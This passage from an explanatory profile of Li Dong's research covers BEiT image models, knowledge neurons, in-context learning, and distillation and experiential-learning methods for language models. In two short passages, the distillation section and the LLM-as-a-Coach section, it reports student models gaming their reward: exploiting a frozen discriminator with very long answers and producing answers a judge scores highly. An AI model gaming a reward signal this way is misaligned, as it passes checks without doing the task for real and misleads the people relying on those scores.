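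This seems to contradict BEiT's ablation, but when He and colleagues reran BEiT's code at large size, they also found that pixels did worse than tokens, by 1.7 points. Both results are probably right, and the value of tokens depends on the rest of the design. In BEiT, a single network has to both encode the image and produce the prediction, so its last layers may become specialized in pixel detail. MAE leaves much of that work to the small network. Tokens were therefore one good solution to the problem of pixel detail, though they required more computation than MAE's.

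The extra images used to train DALL-E's tokenizer can't explain much of BEiT's performance. Kaiming He and his coauthors pointed out that there were 250 million of them, but Bao and his coauthors had already trained a replacement tokenizer on ImageNet alone, and BEiT's accuracy dropped only from 82.86% to 82.70%. The tokenizer does, however, add a training stage and a good deal of computation.

### BEiT v2: better tokens

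In *BEiT v2*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) kept the visual tokens but changed what they stand for. They argued that the DALL-E tokens still mostly described colour and texture, because their purpose was to redraw the image, and they wanted tokens that carried meaning, as words do. Zhiliang Peng, another intern, is first author, Dong second and Bao third.

They trained a new tokenizer to reproduce the output of an existing vision model, the teacher, in place of the pixels. The tokenizer computes a vector hᵢ for each patch and compares it with 8,192 stored vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. The token is the number of the closest one, with all vectors scaled to length 1:

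zᵢ = the j for which ‖hᵢ − vⱼ‖ is smallest

A decoder then receives only the chosen stored vectors and is trained to reproduce the teacher's vector for every patch. Patches with similar content tend to get the same token even when they look different. Token 7856, for example, mostly represents the eyes of people, cats, dogs, fish and snakes, though it was also assigned to a spot on a fish's body.

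The second change addressed the weak linear-probe results. BEiT v2 has one extra vector for the image as a whole, and a small separate network predicts the hidden tokens from this vector and patch vectors from an earlier layer. The prediction is easier if the extra vector holds a good summary of the image, so the main network learns to put one there.

| | ImageNet, base | ImageNet, large | ADE20K, base | ADE20K, large | Linear probe, base |
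|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 83.2 | 85.2 | 47.1 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 85.9 | 48.1 | 53.6 | 67.8 |
| BEiT v2 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 53.1 | 56.7 | 80.1 |

(The ADE20K scores for BEiT are from He and his coauthors, who reran it with a different output layer.)

These are large gains, but BEiT v2's teacher was OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, while MAE used only ImageNet. CLIP itself, fine-tuned in the same way, scores 84.9 at base size. A fairer comparison is with the version of BEiT v2 whose teacher was DINO, which was also trained only on ImageNet. That version scored 84.4 on ImageNet and 49.2 on ADE20K, compared with 83.6 and 48.1 for MAE. Better tokens do seem to help, but a good part of the lead in the table comes from CLIP.

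### BEiT-3: images and text together

*Image as a Foreign Language* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) extended masked prediction to images and text in one model, BEiT-3. Wenhui Wang, Bao and Dong are equal contributors, in that order. As the title suggests, once an image is a sequence of tokens, the network can treat it like a sentence in another language, and an image with its caption like a sentence with its translation.

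BEiT-3 has only one training task. The program hides 40% of the patches in an image, 15% of the words in a text on its own, and 50% of the words in a caption, and the network fills them in. With half the caption missing, the network often needs the picture to predict the words. Each layer uses the same attention weights for all inputs, then sends image patches and words through separate sets of weights. The model has 1.9 billion weights and trained on 14 million images, 21 million image-text pairs and 160 gigabytes of text.

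BEiT-3 set records on several benchmarks. On NLVR2, where a program judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, it scored 92.6%, against 87.0% for the previous best model. It scored 84.0 on answering questions about images, up from 82.3. On ADE20K, which tests labelling each pixel of an image, it scored 62.8, up from 61.4. To write captions, the team reused UniLM's sequence-to-sequence mask, with the image patches as input and the caption as output.

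Wang and colleagues stress that they trained BEiT-3 only on public data. The images and text were public, but the visual tokens came from the BEiT v2 tokenizer, whose standard version was trained with CLIP as its teacher. OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so private data probably influenced BEiT-3 indirectly.

### What researchers use now

All these scores date from 2019 to 2022, and the field has changed since. Today's large language models mostly train left to right, by predicting the next word, and they handle understanding tasks by writing out the answer. One model handles both understanding and generation, as UniLM's designers wanted, but it usually uses only the left-to-right mask.

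DINOv3, a descendant of the DINO that BEiT competed with, is a common point of comparison for vision models trained without labels. Siméoni and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reported that Meta's model beat specialized systems on a broad range of tasks without any fine-tuning. It trains by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher that is a slowly changing average of the student. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), which uses DINOv3 as a strong baseline for ultrasound images, the largest version has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.689 billion images from Instagram. *CODI* (2026) reports that a newer method beat one of DINOv3's main techniques by 2.9 points at labelling pixels, in a test with small models.

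Another approach, I-JEPA, hides part of an image and predicts a network's internal vectors for that part rather than its pixels or tokens. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) builds on this method, on the grounds that predicting pixels or tokens typically yields less abstract features. The original BEiT's poor linear probe results fit that criticism, but BEiT v2's much better results suggest that the problem depends on which tokens the model predicts.

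Researchers still train models by hiding patches. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, combines DINO's training with iBOT, in which a student network predicts a teacher network's output for hidden patches. The target is another network's description of the patch, as it was for the BEiT v2 tokenizer, but iBOT's teacher improves during training and the method doesn't require building a separate tokenizer first.

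## What has he found out about language models, and what is he working on now?

From about 2020, students Dong mentored at Microsoft also studied how pre-trained models arrive at their answers. In the first of these studies, *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) scored every attention link in BERT. They raised the attention weights gradually from zero to their normal values and added up how strongly the prediction responded to each link. They found that a link can have a large weight and still contribute very little to the prediction.

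### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the few neurons that matter most when a model recalls a particular fact. These neurons are in the feed-forward network that follows the attention step in each layer of a Transformer. The network uses a word's vector to compute a value, called an activation, for each of a few thousand neurons. Each neuron also has a stored vector, and the network's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

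They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Suppose w̄ is a neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is w. The neuron's score is

Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The program raises the neuron from zero to its normal value (w̄) in 20 steps, measures how steeply the probability changes at each step (P′), and adds up the results. If the other neurons stay fixed, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount the probability would fall if the neuron were turned off.

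A neuron can score highly because of a sentence's grammar or wording, so the researchers tried about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left about four neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

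Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The drop is partly a result of the method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. A test on sentences from the web is better evidence. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact (such as Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" hidden), but 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half.

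Dai and his coauthors also tried to replace facts with false ones by editing the stored vectors. The false answer became the model's first choice 34.4% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons. They called these studies preliminary.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that knowledge neurons hold patterns of wording, not knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar and found one BERT neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Turning off the second neuron made plural words like "several" less likely, as expected, but it also affected "scattered", which is not a plural word but appears more often with plural nouns.

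The edits were also weak. Turning off the grammar neurons changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They also tested ROME, a later method that edits the same part of the network and changes the intended answer far more reliably. After ROME changed the model's answer about who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

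These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model stores a fact in a few neurons and that editing those neurons is enough to replace it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that certain neurons affect whether the model states a fact. The method also finds neurons linked to grammar, so it isn't specific to facts, but facts could still depend on neurons of their own.

More recent studies have reached different conclusions, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) offers the most direct challenge. It describes a replication in which much the same neurons scored highly for nearly all of 20 prompts, even though the prompts were about different facts. Turning off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. However, the replication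 covered only one layer and used 20 neurons per prompt, whereas Dai and his coauthors kept about four that recurred across phrasings.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found something closer to the original idea, most clearly in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing a single neuron could stop the model from recalling facts about one person or thing, and activating it was often enough to bring them back. It also responded to misspellings of the name and to the name in other languages. But the neuron seems to identify whom or what the text is about, and the facts themselves may be elsewhere.

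A third possibility is that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning off more of the neurons linked to a relation damaged more facts, and that some neurons served several relations. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that a model often holds more facts than it has neurons, so a neuron must take part in several. It proposes working with features, which are patterns across many neurons, and reports that editing features erased private information more successfully than editing neurons did. Researchers still use the general approach despite this dispute. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes finding the parts of a model that matter to a behaviour as a standard first step before trying to change it.

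### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, works like a hidden form of fine-tuning. Damai Dai is again the first author, and Dong is third.

Their argument starts from a simplified form of attention, without the exponentials that make the weights sum to one. Each word i in the prompt has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the word that the model is processing has a query vector q. The sum over the prompt then splits into the words of the question and the words of the examples:

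output = Σ_question vᵢ(kᵢ·q) + Σ_examples vⱼ(kⱼ·q)

= (Σ_question vᵢkᵢᵀ) q + (Σ_examples vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

= (W₀ + ΔW) q

vkᵀ is the table of numbers made by multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding ΔW to a table of weights W₀. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, also changes the weights by adding a sum of such products, each made from an input and the error on that input.

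Attention resembles gradient descent only in mathematical form. Each product in gradient descent includes a vector that measures the network's error, whereas attention has a value vector in that position, which the algebra doesn't require to measure error.

The researchers tested whether in-context learning and fine-tuning behave alike, using two GPT models and six classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its key and value weights on the same examples in the same order. In-context learning correctly answered more than 85% of the questions that the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because in-context learning was usually much more accurate overall (92.7% against 73.9% on one dataset of film reviews) and would have got many of those questions right even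 if the two methods worked differently. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that real models don't behave as the analogy predicts. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas in-context learning depends heavily on the order. Dai and his coauthors had trained on one example at a time, so this argument alone doesn't refute them. But in tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning was also much more sensitive to order than training methods that take examples in sequence. In-context learning and gradient descent also favoured different next words. Shen and colleagues concede that the claim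 they tested, an equivalence for any pre-trained model and any task, may be too strong.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues did more damage to the experimental evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They repeated the comparison of attention outputs using one of the same GPT models and found that a step in the calculation had inflated the scores. Without that step, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Networks with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored about as high as the trained model, so the measure can't be picking up a skill that the model acquired in training.

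Part of the original idea has since found firmer support. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that text in a prompt has exactly the same effect as a change to the weights of the feed-forward network that comes next. If a is the attention output without that text, d is the difference the text makes, and W is the network's first table of weights, the change is

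ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), so the modified network computes without the text what the original computes with it. The proof doesn't require simplified attention, but it doesn't establish that models learn by gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues note that any series of additions to the weights can be written in that form, and prove an exact match with ordinary training only for a simplified network whose weights they chose.

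### New designs and new ways to train

Dong's recent papers are mostly about building and training language models. *Differential Transformer* (2024), by Tianzhu Ye, Dong and others, computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other, which cancels much of the attention to irrelevant words. The model performed about as well as an ordinary Transformer when it had roughly 65% of the size or was trained on roughly 65% of the text.

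Li Dong is the second author, after Qingxiu Dong, of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025). The paper describes a training method in which a model reasons in writing before it predicts the next word of an ordinary text, and gets a reward if the prediction is right. A model with 14 billion weights trained this way predicted words about as accurately as a reasoning model with 32 billion.

Since late 2025, several of his papers have dealt with how a model can learn from its own output. One use for this is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, but this only trains it to continue the teacher's sentences. In use, it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, usually guided by the probabilities that the teacher gives to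 each word. These probabilities aren't available if the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), by Ye, Dong and four colleagues, gets around this with a generative adversarial network, the arrangement to which Dong had compared a student and a supervisor in 2021. A second model, the discriminator, gives a score D to each answer. If t is the teacher's answer to a prompt and s the student's, the discriminator trains to make this quantity small:

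−log σ(D(t) − D(s)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The quantity is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher. The student trains by reinforcement learning, which makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. Both models keep training, so the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences as the student improves. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing very long answers.

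The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which supplied answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. GPT-4o graded the results on 500 other prompts from the same collection:

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The largest student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but it had been less than two points behind before any distillation, so this test is weak evidence of how close the two models are. The comparison between training methods is more informative. People usually preferred the new method's answers, and it also won on three other sets of prompts, where ordinary fine-tuning helped little or did harm. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty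 is now to turn the discriminator's scores into a useful training signal.

### Learning from experience

The next step was to do without the stronger teacher. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Qingxiu Dong, Ye and Li Dong, who are equal contributors, and three colleagues use a copy of the model itself as the teacher, and give the copy notes on what the model has experienced. They tested the idea on two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of three by three squares with two holes in it. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work them out from the game's responses. Training goes through a loop:

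1. The model plays a number of games, and the program records its moves and the game's responses in words.
2. The model reads these records one after another and writes notes on the likely rules and on good strategies, adding to the notes it already has. It does this ten times, which produces ten different sets of notes.
3. The program takes records of further games and cuts them off at each point where the model had to move.
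4. From each of these points, the model writes a response without any notes. A frozen copy of the model receives the same position together with one set of notes, and computes its own probabilities for each word of that response.
5. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.
6. The updated model plays new games, and the loop starts again.

The fifth step uses a method that Ye, Dong and three colleagues had published the month before. If p(w) is the model's probability for word w and q(w) is the copy's, training reduces the sum

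Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

averaged over the positions in the response. Suppose the model is evenly split between "right" and "down", but the copy, whose notes warn about holes, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero once the model gives the same probabilities without the notes. Nobody has to supply a score or a correct answer.

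On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights solved 7.3% of new maps at first, 23.8% with notes in its prompt, and 31.1% after training, without the notes. Notes from a larger model helped it less (22.7% after training), perhaps because they described strategies it couldn't carry out. On Sokoban, another model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% after one round, but reached only 7.8% when trained on the raw records instead of notes. Further rounds brought further gains. The Frozen Lake model did about as well as before on a separate test of following instructions.

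The paper presents this as a way for models to keep improving after release by learning from real use. Real use is very different from grids of nine squares, where the trained model still failed on most maps. The games also give clear feedback on whether a move has worked, which users often don't.

In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) moved on to open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to check. The usual approach has a judge model score each response, perhaps from 1 to 10, and trains on the score alone. Ye and his coauthors have the judge write general advice instead, then train the model as in the game experiments, with the advice in place of the notes. They calculate that a score carries at most 3.3 bits of information and a page of advice up to 17,600, though they acknowledge that the usable amount may be far smaller.

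They compared the two approaches with two models, two sources of feedback and five tests. Advice did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Training on scores produced the larger gain on the training prompts but the smaller one on new prompts, which suggests the model had partly learned to produce answers the judge scores highly. GPT-4o graded all the tests and had also written the marking criteria for training, so the results may reflect its biases.

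*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye et al., September 2026) trains the coach and leaves the player unchanged. The coach reads a failed or successful attempt and writes advice, and it is rewarded if the player's next attempt succeeds. Guanheng Chen, Ye and Dong contributed equally to the paper.

| Success rate (%) | Frozen Lake (1.7B) | Sokoban (4B) | Mathematics (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
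| First attempt | 7.4 | 3.8 | 75.8 |
| Second attempt, after rereading the first | 36.5 | 10.6 | 77.8 |
| Second attempt, with an untrained coach | 23.4 | 7.6 | 81.9 |
| Second attempt, with a trained coach | 65.4 | 23.6 | 82.9 |

Training the coach made a large difference in the games but very little in mathematics, where the problem already contains all the information the player needs. The 65.4% isn't comparable with the earlier 31.1% on Frozen Lake, because here the player gets a second try at the same map and the coach's advice may have included the locations of the holes. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained coaches whose reward depended on success on other maps. These coaches' advice carried over to new maps much better, evidently because it had to describe the rules of the game.
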